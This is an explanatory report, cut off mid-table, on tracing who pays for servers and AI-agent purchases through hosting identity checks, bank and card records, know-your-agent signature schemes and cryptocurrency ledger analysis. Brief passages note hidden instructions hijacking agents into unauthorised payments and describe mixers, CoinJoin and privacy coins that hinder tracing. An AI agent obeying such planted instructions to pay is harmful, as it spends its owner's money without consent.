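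Cloudzy, which sells virtual private servers, has faced complaints about its customers for years. In August 2023 Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, accused it of renting servers to anonymous customers for cryptocurrency. Halcyon linked Cloudzy's servers to ransomware gangs and to hacking groups that it associated with governments including those of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It estimated that 40% to 60% of the servers supported potentially malicious activity. Cloudzy's chief executive disputed this and put the share of malicious clients at about 2%.

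The two figures do not necessarily conflict, since one counts servers and the other counts clients, and a few clients can rent many servers. Neither side published enough to settle the matter. Halcyon also has a product to sell, and "potentially malicious" is a broad category. Its researchers could establish from outside that attacks came from Cloudzy's machines, but not who had rented them. If the company had asked for little more than an email address and a cryptocurrency payment, its own staff may not have known either.

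In November 2026 Cloudzy decided to require identity checks for customers who pay in cryptocurrency, after complaints from researchers and from Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists. When customers pay this way, a host can't count on a bank to have checked them. The decision came more than three years after Halcyon's report.

Halcyon also described Cloudzy as a company registered in the United States but run from Tehran. Under the 2024 proposal, a company organised under US law would have counted as a US provider wherever its staff worked, and would have had to verify its foreign customers however they paid. Without such a rule, the pressure on Cloudzy came from complaints. Complaints can work on a host that needs other networks to accept its traffic, but some hosts advertise that they ignore them, and a blocklist gives those hosts much less reason to change.

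### Cost, privacy, false documents and displacement

Most commenters told the department in 2021 that any requirement would burden providers, and the department accepted that at least some would face compliance costs. It tried to reduce those costs by letting each provider design checks to suit its own risks and letting a US reseller adopt the program of the company whose servers it sold. Hetzner's decision suggests that identity checks are affordable even for a host that serves individual developers and start-ups, and its supplier doesn't charge for rejected applicants. But a host that checks identities voluntarily can choose the cheapest method that keeps fraud down. The 2024 proposal would also have required providers to identify beneficial owners, keep written programs and allow government inspection, so Hetzner's experience doesn't show what complying would have cost.

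CDT, a digital-rights group, supported the aim of the 2024 proposal but objected to how much data it demanded. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, CDT warned that Americans would have to produce documents or other information to prove that they were US persons, even though the rule was about foreigners. It said that collecting customers' details and storing them for a long time conflicted with good practice on data minimisation, and possibly with EU law. It also argued that the reports on AI training would force providers to give the government subscriber information for which the Stored Communications Act requires a subpoena or other legal process.

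The last of these arguments rests on legal texts rather than forecasts. It looks strong, but it applies to the automatic reports, which the department could have dropped while keeping the identity checks. Investigators would still have needed a subpoena to see the results. The argument about stored data is harder to answer. The proposal would have required providers to limit access to the records and suggested encrypting them, but a copy of a passport is valuable to thieves wherever it is kept, and each additional host that collects such documents gives thieves another place to steal them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at one of its customer-service suppliers may have exposed photographs of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users.

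Other commenters told the department that checks would be useless because capable attackers would evade them. Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* describes a survey by Regula, which sells identity-verification products. Cryptocurrency firms named document fraud as their biggest concern, ahead of deepfakes, and 44% of them reported AI-assisted or automated activity among customers going through identity checks, compared with 31% in other industries. Regula adds that such automation isn't proof of fraud, since an agent may be acting for a genuine customer. The commenters' objection depends on how many false identities pass a host's check, which the survey doesn't measure because it covers only what firms worry about and notice.

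An identity check that fails to catch an impostor can still leave evidence for an investigator. The impostor has to submit a document image and usually a photograph, from some internet address and at a recorded time, and may reuse the same material elsewhere. But the document may belong to a real person who had nothing to do with the server, so an investigator who trusts a "verified" name too readily may pursue the wrong person.

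The evidence that customers will go abroad is better, though most of it comes from the trade in chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. Data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could no longer lawfully buy the same chips at home. A customer who is only asked for a passport has much less reason to move, unless that customer wants to avoid being identified.

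The bureau responded by using US export law, which applies to the chips wherever they go. Its November 2026 rule covers foreign data centres and separately requires licences for many chip shipments to those four countries and Brazil. Washington has no comparable power over a foreign host that uses ordinary servers, so customers who moved to one to avoid an identity check would be harder to follow.

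India's directions are a closer comparison because they require identity checks and also cover virtual private network (VPN) services, which replace a user's IP address with their own. In 2022, ExpressVPN and several other VPN companies removed their physical servers from India rather than comply. Because these companies sell privacy, their departure is weak evidence of how ordinary hosts would respond, but it shows that a national rule can drive out the services whose customers most want to stay unidentified. Any records those services keep are then outside the country and harder for its investigators to obtain.

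## What do banks and card networks know when an agent pays?

Banks have to collect a customer's identifying details before opening an account, whether a person or an AI agent will use it to pay. When an agent pays by card, the merchant may receive only a substitute for the card number, but the card issuer can match the payment to an account and name the cardholder. Visa, Mastercard and other companies are developing know-your-agent checks, which establish which agent is paying, for whom and with what permission. These schemes are new, and an agent that hasn't registered with one looks like any other customer.

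### How a bank identifies its customer

A US bank must collect a name, an address and an identification number from each new customer, and a date of birth from each individual, according to eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. US customers give a taxpayer number, while foreign customers can give the number of a passport or another government document. A company must give a physical location, such as its main office.

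An AI agent can't be the customer under these rules, because the customer has to be a person or a legal entity. If a human representative opens an account for someone else, the bank must identify the person represented, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners. The same reasoning suggests that when a program fills in the form, the customer is the person or entity it is acting for.

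The bank must also verify the details within a reasonable time after opening the account. As in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers, the bank needs only a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is, based on documents, outside records or both. The customer doesn't have to visit a branch, and someone using another person's details may pass the check.

Banks keep these records much longer than cloud providers keep most logs. A US bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its record of how it verified them for five years after making that record. If a customer used a passport to open an account in January 2020 and the account is still open, the bank must still have the customer's name and identification number, but it may have deleted its description of the passport in January 2025.

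Besides identifying their customers, banks have to report suspicious activity, which FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treats as a separate duty. They also have to send the payer's details with many transfers, a requirement often called the travel rule. The table gives the main thresholds in the US Bank Secrecy Act regulations, the EU's anti-money-laundering directive and its 2023 regulation on transfers of funds.

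| Duty | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an account holder | Any amount | Any amount |
| Report suspicious activity | $5,000 or more for banks | Any amount |
| Send the payer's details with a bank transfer | $3,000 or more | Any amount, but with fewer details for some transfers, including those of €1,000 or less to a bank outside the EU |

An agent's $40 server bill would not require a report by itself, but US banks add related transactions together when applying the $5,000 threshold for reporting suspicious activity. They can also report smaller amounts voluntarily. They normally have 30 days to file after detecting the activity, or 60 if they have no suspect. Reports go to the government, and banks are not allowed to tell the customer about them.

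The sender's bank must pass on the sender's name, address and account number when a transfer reaches the US threshold. For transfers within the EU, the sender's bank may send only the account numbers, but it must supply more information within three working days if the recipient's bank asks.

These transfer rules don't ensure that every merchant receives the cardholder's verified name. The EU regulation exempts card payments for goods and services if the card number accompanies the payment, and the US rule mainly concerns wire transfers. An investigator tracing a card purchase therefore usually starts with the card number and asks the issuer for the name.

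### How a card payment leads to a name

Suppose an agent pays $40 by card for a month's use of a server. The payment normally passes through four companies:

1. The merchant, here the hosting company, receives the card details and creates the order.
2. The acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles the merchant's card payments, sends a request for approval to the card network.
3. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, passes the request to the issuer.
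4. The issuer, the cardholder's bank, finds the account, checks for fraud and sufficient funds, and approves or declines the payment.

The merchant may receive a token instead of the real card number. A token is a substitute number that works only under certain conditions, such as with one merchant or on one device. The network or another token provider matches the token to the real number before the issuer decides whether to approve the payment. Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes agents presenting such tokens to merchants, and Mastercard offers "agentic tokens" that can also carry limits on individual transactions.

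Tokens make stolen merchant records less useful to thieves, but they don't hide the account from the issuer.

| Company | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The order, the details the buyer entered, the buyer's IP address, and a card number or token | The cardholder's verified identity |
| Acquirer | The merchant's identity, the amount, the time, and a card number or token | The cardholder's verified identity |
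| Card network | The merchant's identity, the amount, the time and the card number | The cardholder's verified identity and the list of items |
| Issuer | The cardholder's verified identity, the merchant, the amount and the time | The list of items |

The issuer can see that its customer paid a hosting company $40, but normally not which server the customer rented. The hosting company knows which server it was, but may not know the cardholder's real name. An investigator can use the payment reference to connect the two records through the acquirer and the network. In the United States, a grand jury subpoena is generally enough to obtain the bank records.

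The name on the merchant's order can be misleading. Some card systems compare parts of the billing address with the issuer's records, but the merchant may accept any name the buyer enters. If the name on the order differs from the one in the issuer's records, the issuer's records are usually better evidence of who holds the card.

The cardholder may also have several agents. A business can give each agent its own virtual card, a separate card number that draws on the same account, and record which agent has which number. It can then tell which agent paid for the server. If all the agents share one number, the business may be unable to tell them apart, as with a shared cloud credential.

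### Company accounts and prepaid cards

When a company holds the card, it may be hard to tell from the company's name who runs it. A US Treasury rule from 2016 requires banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company customer, and one person with significant control over it. In a firm with five equal partners, each owns 20%, so the bank may have to identify only the person in control.

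In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. Banks must still identify them when the company opens its first account, when they have reason to doubt the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). If a company opened its first account in 2024 and changed owners in 2026, a bank with no reason to question its records may open a second account and still have only the previous owners' names.

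Investigators have also lost much of a separate government database of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act had required many US companies to report their owners to FinCEN, but an interim rule exempted them in March 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that makes the exemption permanent. FinCEN will delete the information it has collected about people it reasonably believes are US persons.

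The rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies must still report owners who aren't US persons if they have registered with a US state or tribal authority to do business there and don't qualify for an exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

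The Treasury argues that ownership reporting burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that ending it doesn't compromise national security. The database gave investigators a name to check even if they didn't know where a company banked, but it didn't prove ownership, because people who wanted to hide could have filed false information. Losing the database matters less when an investigation starts with a card payment, because investigators can identify the issuer from the card number, and the issuer has its own record of the owners.

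EU countries keep registers of company owners. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them in 2022, but public authorities can still consult them.

Low-value prepaid products can leave investigators without a customer name. For example, some issuers don't have to identify the buyer of a non-reloadable gift card. EU law lets member states waive some identity checks for certain prepaid products that hold no more than €150, but the waiver doesn't cover online payments above €50. These limits allow a small server bill but not large purchases, and some merchants refuse prepaid cards.

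A prepaid card without a named holder can still leave evidence of who bought it. The issuer may know where and when a shop activated the card, and the shop may have camera footage or a record of how the buyer paid. A bank card payment may lead to a name, but if the buyer paid cash and the shop has deleted its footage, the prepaid card's records may not be enough to identify anyone.

### How a signed web request identifies an agent

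A payment record can identify the cardholder without showing that an agent made the purchase. Know-your-agent checks are meant to show this. The card networks have based theirs on Web Bot Auth, a proposal for attaching digital signatures to the requests that automated programs send to websites. Websites have usually recognised such programs by their IP addresses and the names they give themselves. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that programs can fake both. They work with Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites.

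The agent's developer creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and places the public key in a directory. The agent uses the private key to calculate a signature from parts of its request. A website can check the signature with the public key, but can't use that key to create a new signature.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use this method, and each company runs a directory for the agents that register with it. Each request includes an identifier for the key, a start and expiry time, and a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. It also has a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. For merchants that use Cloudflare to check the requests, Cloudflare:

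1. confirms that the request contains the signature fields;
2. uses the key identifier to find the public key;
3. checks that the request has not expired;
4. checks that nobody has recently used the same nonce;
5. checks the browsing or payment tag;
6. reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed;
7. uses the public key to check the signature against that text.

In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature is valid for one hour and covers the website's name and the page address. If someone copied the request and sent it to another shop, the signature wouldn't match that shop's name. If they sent it to the same shop again, Cloudflare could reject it because the nonce had already been used. To protect the contents of an order, the agent would have to sign those too.

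Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking the signature on an agent's request as the merchant's main task. According to Visa, the request can also include payment information and indicate whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. The merchant can use these details to link the agent to a particular customer.

The signature shows only that someone with access to the registered key signed the request. Thousands of customers using the same shopping agent may share one key, so an investigator would need the payment details or the developer's records to tell them apart. A valid signature also doesn't rule out a stolen key or hidden instructions that have taken over an honest customer's agent. The signature can help an investigation months later only if the merchant, Cloudflare or someone else has kept a record of it.

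### How Verifiable Intent records the customer's consent

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* points out that a valid card credential may show that an agent can pay, but not that it should make a particular purchase. *Verifiable Intent*, a separate scheme that Mastercard developed with Google, is meant to record what the customer allowed. Mastercard published it in March 2026 as a draft that other companies can use and revise. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), describes it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a record of who the cardholder is, what they authorised and what the agent did.

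Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls from a particular shop for less than $300. The record has three layers:

1. The company that provides the card credential signs a statement containing details such as the customer's email address and the last four digits of the card. The statement also includes the public key of the customer's device and lasts about a year.
2. The device signs the customer's limits, including the price, the shop and the permitted items. It also names the key that the agent must use. This permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
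3. The agent signs the final payment details for the card network and the final order for the merchant. These last about five minutes.

Each of the first two layers specifies the key that must sign the next, so a verifier can trace the agent's purchase back to the customer's device and the company that provided the credential. The payment and order records also contain matching codes, so investigators can link the network's record to the merchant's.

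Customers can also approve an exact purchase themselves. In that case, the first two layers are enough, because the agent only passes the approval on. The second layer then lasts about 15 minutes.

The scheme can enforce a price limit, but it treats brand, colour and size only as information. If the agent tried to spend $320 on the racket and balls, the price check would fail. If it bought a $250 racket in the wrong size from the right shop, the purchase could still pass. A valid record may therefore show that the agent stayed within its enforceable limits, but not that the customer got what they wanted.

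The scheme also limits what each company can see. The network receives the final payment details, while the merchant receives the order. This protects customers' privacy, but an investigator may need both companies' records to understand the whole purchase.

The draft doesn't cover how card providers enrol or how companies manage their keys. It also depends on someone correctly identifying the customer at the start. If the issuer gave the card to an impostor, all three signatures could be valid and still lead to the wrong person. The three layers, as Mastercard outlines them, also don't identify the model session that chose the racket.

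### The joint framework and the first pilots

If every payment company runs its own scheme, an agent recognised by one may be unknown to another. On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they had begun work on a shared know-your-agent framework (Ant International, 2026). Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects digital wallets with merchants. It already has a protocol that gives each agent a digital identity and a trust rating, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*.

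The joint framework would link every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business. It would also set shared certification requirements and monitor agents' transactions. The three companies would keep their own procedures for verifying agents and approving payments. They plan to work on common approaches in Singapore through a platform convened by the country's central bank.

The operator link would help investigators most if companies could use it across networks, for example to connect an agent's wallet payments with its card payments. But so far the companies have announced only that they have begun to collaborate and will explore common principles.

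EMVCo, a standards body owned by card networks, also has a draft framework for payments by agents, which it opened for public comment until 30 September 2026. The framework may later add ways to identify the agent and mark a transaction as made by an agent.

Companies have started testing know-your-agent checks on business payments. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot by Visa and two payment software companies, BILL and Billtrust, in which an agent starts an approved invoice payment. Billtrust authenticates the agent using Visa's protocol, and BILL then completes the payment.

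In a second pilot, an agent belonging to Hyundai Card, a South Korean card issuer, managed euros in a Frankfurt account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain payments unit. The agent could ask a Kinexys agent to exchange currency. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told Daly that Kinexys first verified the requesting agent's identity and authority, then checked the request against a digitally signed mandate. The Kinexys agent could carry out the trade, send the request to a person for review or refuse it.

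Both pilots involve established companies that have agreed to take part. They can show whether a legitimate agent can prove its authority, but they provide little evidence on whether an agent can be traced if its operator never registers it.

### Why checks built around people fit agents badly

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) argue that existing payment checks depend too heavily on a person approving each transaction. They point out that companies designed identity checks and multifactor authentication, such as entering a password and a code from a phone, around human users. Fraud models also look for patterns in human behaviour, and they expect this approach to be ineffective when agents start payments.

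A customer might tell an agent to buy the latest book on a subject when it becomes available, at the best price. Weeks later, the agent chooses a book and a shop. The customer approved the general task but may never have approved that payment. Most payment systems require an instruction that companies can trace to the account holder or a legally recognised representative, so it may be unclear whether the customer authorised the purchase.

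Davidovic and Tourpe suggest separating the agent's decisions from the payment. An agent could choose the book, but a separate system with fixed rules would check the customer's limits before any money moved. They also recommend human approval for high-value or high-risk payments, records of agents' activity, and know-your-agent checks that link financial bots to legal entities.

Their criticism of fraud models is plausible, but they don't give figures for how often the models fail with agents. The models may also flag too many legitimate purchases by agents. Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payment company FinteqHub, gave Daly the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server's IP address, which might look suspicious even if the agent was doing what its owner had asked.

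The authorisation problem in the IMF note also differs from the problem of identifying the account holder. If an agent misunderstands its instructions and buys the wrong book, the issuer can still identify the cardholder, but the cardholder, issuer and merchant may disagree about whether anyone authorised the purchase and who should bear the loss.

### What an unregistered agent looks like

An agent can use a card on an ordinary shopping website without joining any of these schemes. It can open the site in a browser, fill in the order form and enter the card details. The merchant sees an online customer, the card network processes an online payment, and the issuer charges an account with a named holder.

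The merchant may notice an unusual IP address or an order completed too quickly for a person. It may also use 3-D Secure, a system that sends the card issuer information about the buyer's device and can ask the buyer to confirm the payment. These clues may raise suspicion but don't reliably show that an agent made the purchase. EMVCo says the industry may need to do more work to identify agents' transactions consistently.

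Honest operators have a reason to register their agents if it means fewer declined payments, but operators who want to conceal their activity have much less reason to. An investigator can therefore learn very little from a missing signature, since the buyer could be a person, an honest agent that hasn't registered or an agent whose operator wants to hide.

Suppose the issuer traces an unsigned payment to Anna's account. Its records can show that the account is hers, but may not show whether she or her agent made the purchase. That might be clear from her device or the model vendor's logs. If someone stole her card details, the merchant's records of the buyer's IP address, email account and delivery address are likely to be more useful than the issuer's for finding the person responsible.

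## Do cryptocurrency payments hide who paid?

Most cryptocurrency payments hide the payer's name but not the payment. Bitcoin, Ethereum and similar systems record every transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read, so an investigator can follow the money without a subpoena. To learn the payer's name, the investigator usually needs records from an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and has to identify its customers. An AI agent can create a wallet without giving a name, but an investigator can still try to trace where the wallet's money came from.

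### What the public ledger shows

To receive cryptocurrency, a user needs an address, a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number. Wallet software creates a secret number called a private key and calculates the address from it. Whoever holds the key can sign transfers out of the address. No company has to approve any of this, and one person can have thousands of addresses.

The ledger records the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time of each transfer, but no names. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) described Bitcoin as a currency whose owners are anonymous but whose flow is visible to everyone. An address is therefore a pseudonym. If anyone connects it to a person, all earlier transfers from it become evidence about that person too.

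Ledger entries don't expire as cloud logs do, so an investigator who starts a year late can still see every transfer on the ledger, even if the host that received the payment has deleted its own logs. But when one customer of an exchange pays another, the exchange may simply adjust its own books, as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out. The payment then doesn't appear on the ledger, and only the exchange has a record of it.

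### From an address to a name

A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once, and it must be signed with the private key for each one. People rarely share private keys, so investigators assume that one owner controls all the addresses that paid together. They call this the co-spend or multi-input rule. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) notes that the idea already appeared in Bitcoin's founding white paper.

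Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and recorded the addresses that each service used. This gave them 1,070 labelled addresses. They then grouped addresses and extended each label to its whole group, which let them label more than 1.8 million addresses.

Suppose an agent pays for a server in bitcoin, and the server later attacks a website. The host tells the investigator that the payment came from addresses A and B. The ledger shows two further transfers that week:

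| Day | Sent from | Sent to | What the investigator infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A and B | The hosting company | A and B have the same owner |
| Wednesday | B and C | D, an online shop | A, B and C have the same owner |
| Friday | C | E, a deposit address at an exchange | The owner sent money to an account at the exchange |

The investigator would work through these transfers in three steps:

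1. Group the addresses. A and C never pay together, but each pays together with B, so all three go into one group.
2. Follow the money forward. The group's later payments went to D and E.
3. Find a company that knows its customer. Earlier research has labelled E as belonging to an exchange. The investigator serves legal process on the exchange, which looks up the customer to whom it assigned E and names Clara.

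Clara may not have rented the server even if the grouping is right. The owner of A, B and C could have sent her Friday's money to pay for a used laptop. The investigator can check this by tracing where A and B got their money, or by comparing the internet addresses Clara used at the exchange with those in the host's records.

The grouping can also be wrong, because several people can combine their payments in one transaction, called a CoinJoin, with each person signing only for their own addresses. Suppose Wednesday's transaction was a CoinJoin between two strangers both paying the same shop. Ben, who rented the server, owned A and B, and Clara owned C. The ledger would look the same, and the exchange would be right that E is Clara's, but she would have nothing to do with the server.

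*Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that mistakes of this kind can lead to false convictions. Tracing companies try to detect joint transactions and exclude them from the rule. A US court described the contest between these companies and the people avoiding them as a "cat-and-mouse game", in a ruling quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

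The co-spend rule is also of little use on Ethereum, where an ordinary transaction has only one sending address. Investigators there depend more on other patterns, such as one address repeatedly funding several others. Many agents pay on Ethereum or on networks built like it, so the best-studied method of grouping addresses is little help in tracing them.

Mixers and privacy coins make payments harder to trace. A mixer pools coins from many customers and pays them out again, so a payment out of the pool may have many possible sources. A privacy coin, such as Monero, conceals details like the sender and the amount on its ledger. Investigators may still find the payer through an exchange, a seized device or a mistake elsewhere, but they can't simply trace the payment through the ledger.

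### How often tracing is wrong

Small errors can do a lot of damage when a tool applies a rule millions of times. Meiklejohn and colleagues found this with a second rule, which tracked the change from payments. A Bitcoin user has to spend each amount received as a whole. If an address holds 0.5 bitcoin and the bill is 0.1, the wallet sends the remaining 0.4 back to the payer, often at a new address. The researchers used the rule to identify that new address and add it to the payer's group.

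Their first version labelled more than four million change addresses, and they estimated that 13% of the labels were wrong. They reduced the estimated error rate to 0.17% by allowing for the way gambling sites paid out winnings and by waiting a week before labelling an address. The remaining errors still merged Mt. Gox, a large exchange, with the drug market Silk Road and several other businesses in one group of 1.6 million addresses. Because one wrong link can merge two whole groups, the researchers had to exclude more kinds of transaction before they trusted the result. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) later built a set of transactions whose change addresses they knew, and used it to develop more accurate rules and ways of preventing such mergers.

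The simpler co-spend rule is safer, but it has had few tests against reliable records. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) compared the rule's groups with lists of addresses that European crypto companies had to report by law. Judged only on the reported addresses, the rule did well. It never put two companies' addresses in the same group, and it grouped 71% of the address pairs that belonged together.

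The results were much worse when the researchers counted everything in each group. Precision, roughly the share of a group's addresses that belonged to the company, was 36%. Recall, the share of the company's addresses that the group contained, was 44%. One large company accounted for much of the earlier success, and the rule missed some others almost completely. The precision figure may be too low if companies left some of their addresses off the lists. The study tested the basic rule, whereas commercial tools add other evidence and try to filter out joint transactions.

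For a commercial tool, the best evidence comes from Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025), in *Ghost Clusters*. They tested the labels of Chainalysis, the largest tracing company, against the records of three illegal services that police had seized. Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives the figures for each service:

| Service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis found | False positives |
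|---|---|---|
| BestMixer, a mixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market, an illegal marketplace | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market, an illegal marketplace | 95% | 0.11% |

The tool was almost always right when it linked an address to one of these services, but its failure to find a link proved little, especially for the mixer, where it missed three addresses in four. Investigators can therefore treat a match as a strong lead, but they can't clear someone just because the tool found nothing. Three services are a small sample, and when Lubbertsen and colleagues added a second tracing company, they found the results hard to generalise.

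Courts have accepted such tools with less evidence than this. In March 2024 a jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of laundering money through Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that prosecutors said he ran. Prosecutors had used Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software, to link more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer. According to Money Laundering News (2024), a law firm's blog, Reactor had not been peer-reviewed and had no compiled error rate. The government offered a cooperating defendant's check of the tool, which put its accuracy at 99.9146%. An FBI analyst also testified that exchange records regularly confirmed Reactor's labels.

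That testimony is good evidence that the tool produces few false positives. It can't show how many addresses the tool missed, because investigators ask an exchange only about addresses the tool has already linked to it. Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a rival tracing company, told the court for the defence that Chainalysis's labels were "unverifiable". Fortune (2024) reports that she also criticised the industry's lack of a standards body.

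The judge admitted the evidence partly because prosecutors also had forum posts, an analysis of internet addresses and material from Sterlingov's possessions. On 25 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026). Neither ruling gives an error rate for use in later cases, where the tool may provide the only evidence connecting a suspect with a payment.

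### Rules for exchanges and stablecoins

Tracing leads to a name only if some company along the way has one. Exchanges in the United States and the European Union have to identify their customers, much as banks do, and the travel rule requires them to pass the payer's details to the next exchange. Two further laws will add duties in 2027 if not before:

| Rule | Threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|
| US travel rule | $3,000 | In force; FinCEN confirmed in 2019 that it covers cryptocurrency |
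| EU travel rule for cryptocurrency | Any amount | 30 December 2024 |
| US duties for stablecoin issuers, under the GENIUS Act | Any amount | 18 January 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules if that is earlier |
| EU ban on anonymous crypto accounts | Any amount | 10 July 2027 |

The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, lets countries choose a travel-rule threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000. The EU chose to set none for cryptocurrency. Under EU law, the sending exchange must provide the payer's name, account number and ledger address, along with details such as a postal address and an identity document number. It sends this information in a message separate from the public ledger.

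The travel rule works less well when one end of the transfer is a private wallet, meaning one whose user holds the keys. An EU exchange must still collect details about both parties from its customer. For transfers above €1,000, it must also assess whether the customer controls the private wallet. If an operator moved €800 from an exchange to an agent's wallet, the exchange would not have to make that assessment, but it would still have the operator's name and the wallet's address. A transfer between two private wallets involves no exchange, so nobody has to collect these details.

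The authorities can also act through the companies that issue stablecoins. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and its issuer promises to redeem it. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can both block an address so that the tokens in it can't move. They already do this in response to sanctions and police requests.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, will require issuers licensed under it to have that ability. They must be able to block and freeze transactions that break the law, and must obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens. They must also run customer checks and report suspicious activity under the Bank Secrecy Act. But an issuer normally identifies only customers who buy or redeem tokens directly with it. If an agent received its USDC from somebody else, Circle could freeze the agent's wallet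 without knowing whose it was.

The EU ban will stop exchanges and other crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that help to conceal transactions, including through privacy coins. They will also have to identify customers who make one-off transactions of any size, with fuller checks from €1,000. The law doesn't prohibit private wallets, so an agent can keep using one, but the agent's operator will have fewer places in the EU to exchange the contents for euros without giving a name.

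### When an agent pays from its own wallet

An agent that has a private key can sign payments itself, with no card or bank account. Many such payments use x402, an open protocol named after a little-used web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes three steps:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with the 402 code and its payment requirements.
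3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed payment.

A company called a facilitator usually checks the signature and submits the payment to the ledger. Most payments are small and in USDC. *Hardening x402* (2026) cites an estimate that the protocol was handling payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026.

A signed x402 payment contains the wallet addresses of the payer and recipient, the amount, the period in which it is valid and a number that prevents it from being used twice. It doesn't contain the name of the operator or the model, or show that an agent made the payment, since x402 payments look the same on the ledger as other USDC transfers of the same type. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* therefore treats its count of x402 payments as an upper limit.

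The companies involved may know more than the ledger shows. According to *Hardening x402*, each request also carries the web address of the item, a description and a reason for the payment, all in plain text. These go to the seller and then to the facilitator, and neither states how long it keeps them. An agent might write "route data for Ben's Bakery, Tuesday deliveries" as its reason, which would point an investigator to the bakery. The reason might also include a customer's email address or social security number, so the paper proposes software that removes personal details before the agent sends the request.

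That software would protect customers from careless agents, but it would also remove some of the best clues. Investigators would still have the wallet addresses, and the seller's server may have logged the agent's internet address. If a company manages the wallet for the operator, that company should also have account records.

The source of a wallet's money is often a better lead than the payments it makes. Suppose Ben withdraws 50 USDC from an exchange to his agent's wallet, and the agent spends it in 5,000 payments of one cent. All the payments lead back to the same wallet, which leads back to Ben's account at the exchange. The trail is longer if the wallet's money came from other private wallets, as it might if the agent earns enough to pay for its own hosting.

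*Hardening x402* lists hidden instructions that trick an agent into paying among the protocol's known weaknesses. If this happens to Ben's agent, the address that received the money is a better lead than Ben's wallet.

### The Bybit theft

Knowing who stole cryptocurrency can do little for the victim, as the largest theft in its history shows. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. Bybit said that it lost 400,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, and that the attackers had interfered with a transaction to send the money to an unidentified address (Al-Monitor, 2025).

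The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published on 26 February, five days after the theft, blamed a North Korean operation that the FBI calls TraderTraitor, more widely known as the Lazarus Group. It listed 51 Ethereum addresses connected to the operation. Tracing companies had already named Lazarus, according to Cryptonewz (2025). ZachXBT, a pseudonymous independent investigator, did so on the day of the theft. He then reported that the thieves had mixed some of the money with money stolen earlier from another exchange, Phemex.

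Because the ledger is public, investigators could make that comparison within hours, without a court order. But in its notice the FBI named only a government and a group, not the people who carried out the theft, and it didn't set out the evidence. The thieves had also stolen before, so investigators had labelled addresses to compare, which they would not have had for a first-time thief.

Before the notice, the thieves had converted part of the money into bitcoin and other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. The FBI asked exchanges and other companies to block transactions from the listed addresses. Ether has no issuer that can freeze it, so recovery depended on the money passing through a company able and willing to stop it.

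Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, gave an account of the money on 21 April 2025, two months after the theft. He valued the total at about $1.4 billion and divided it as follows:

| Status | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
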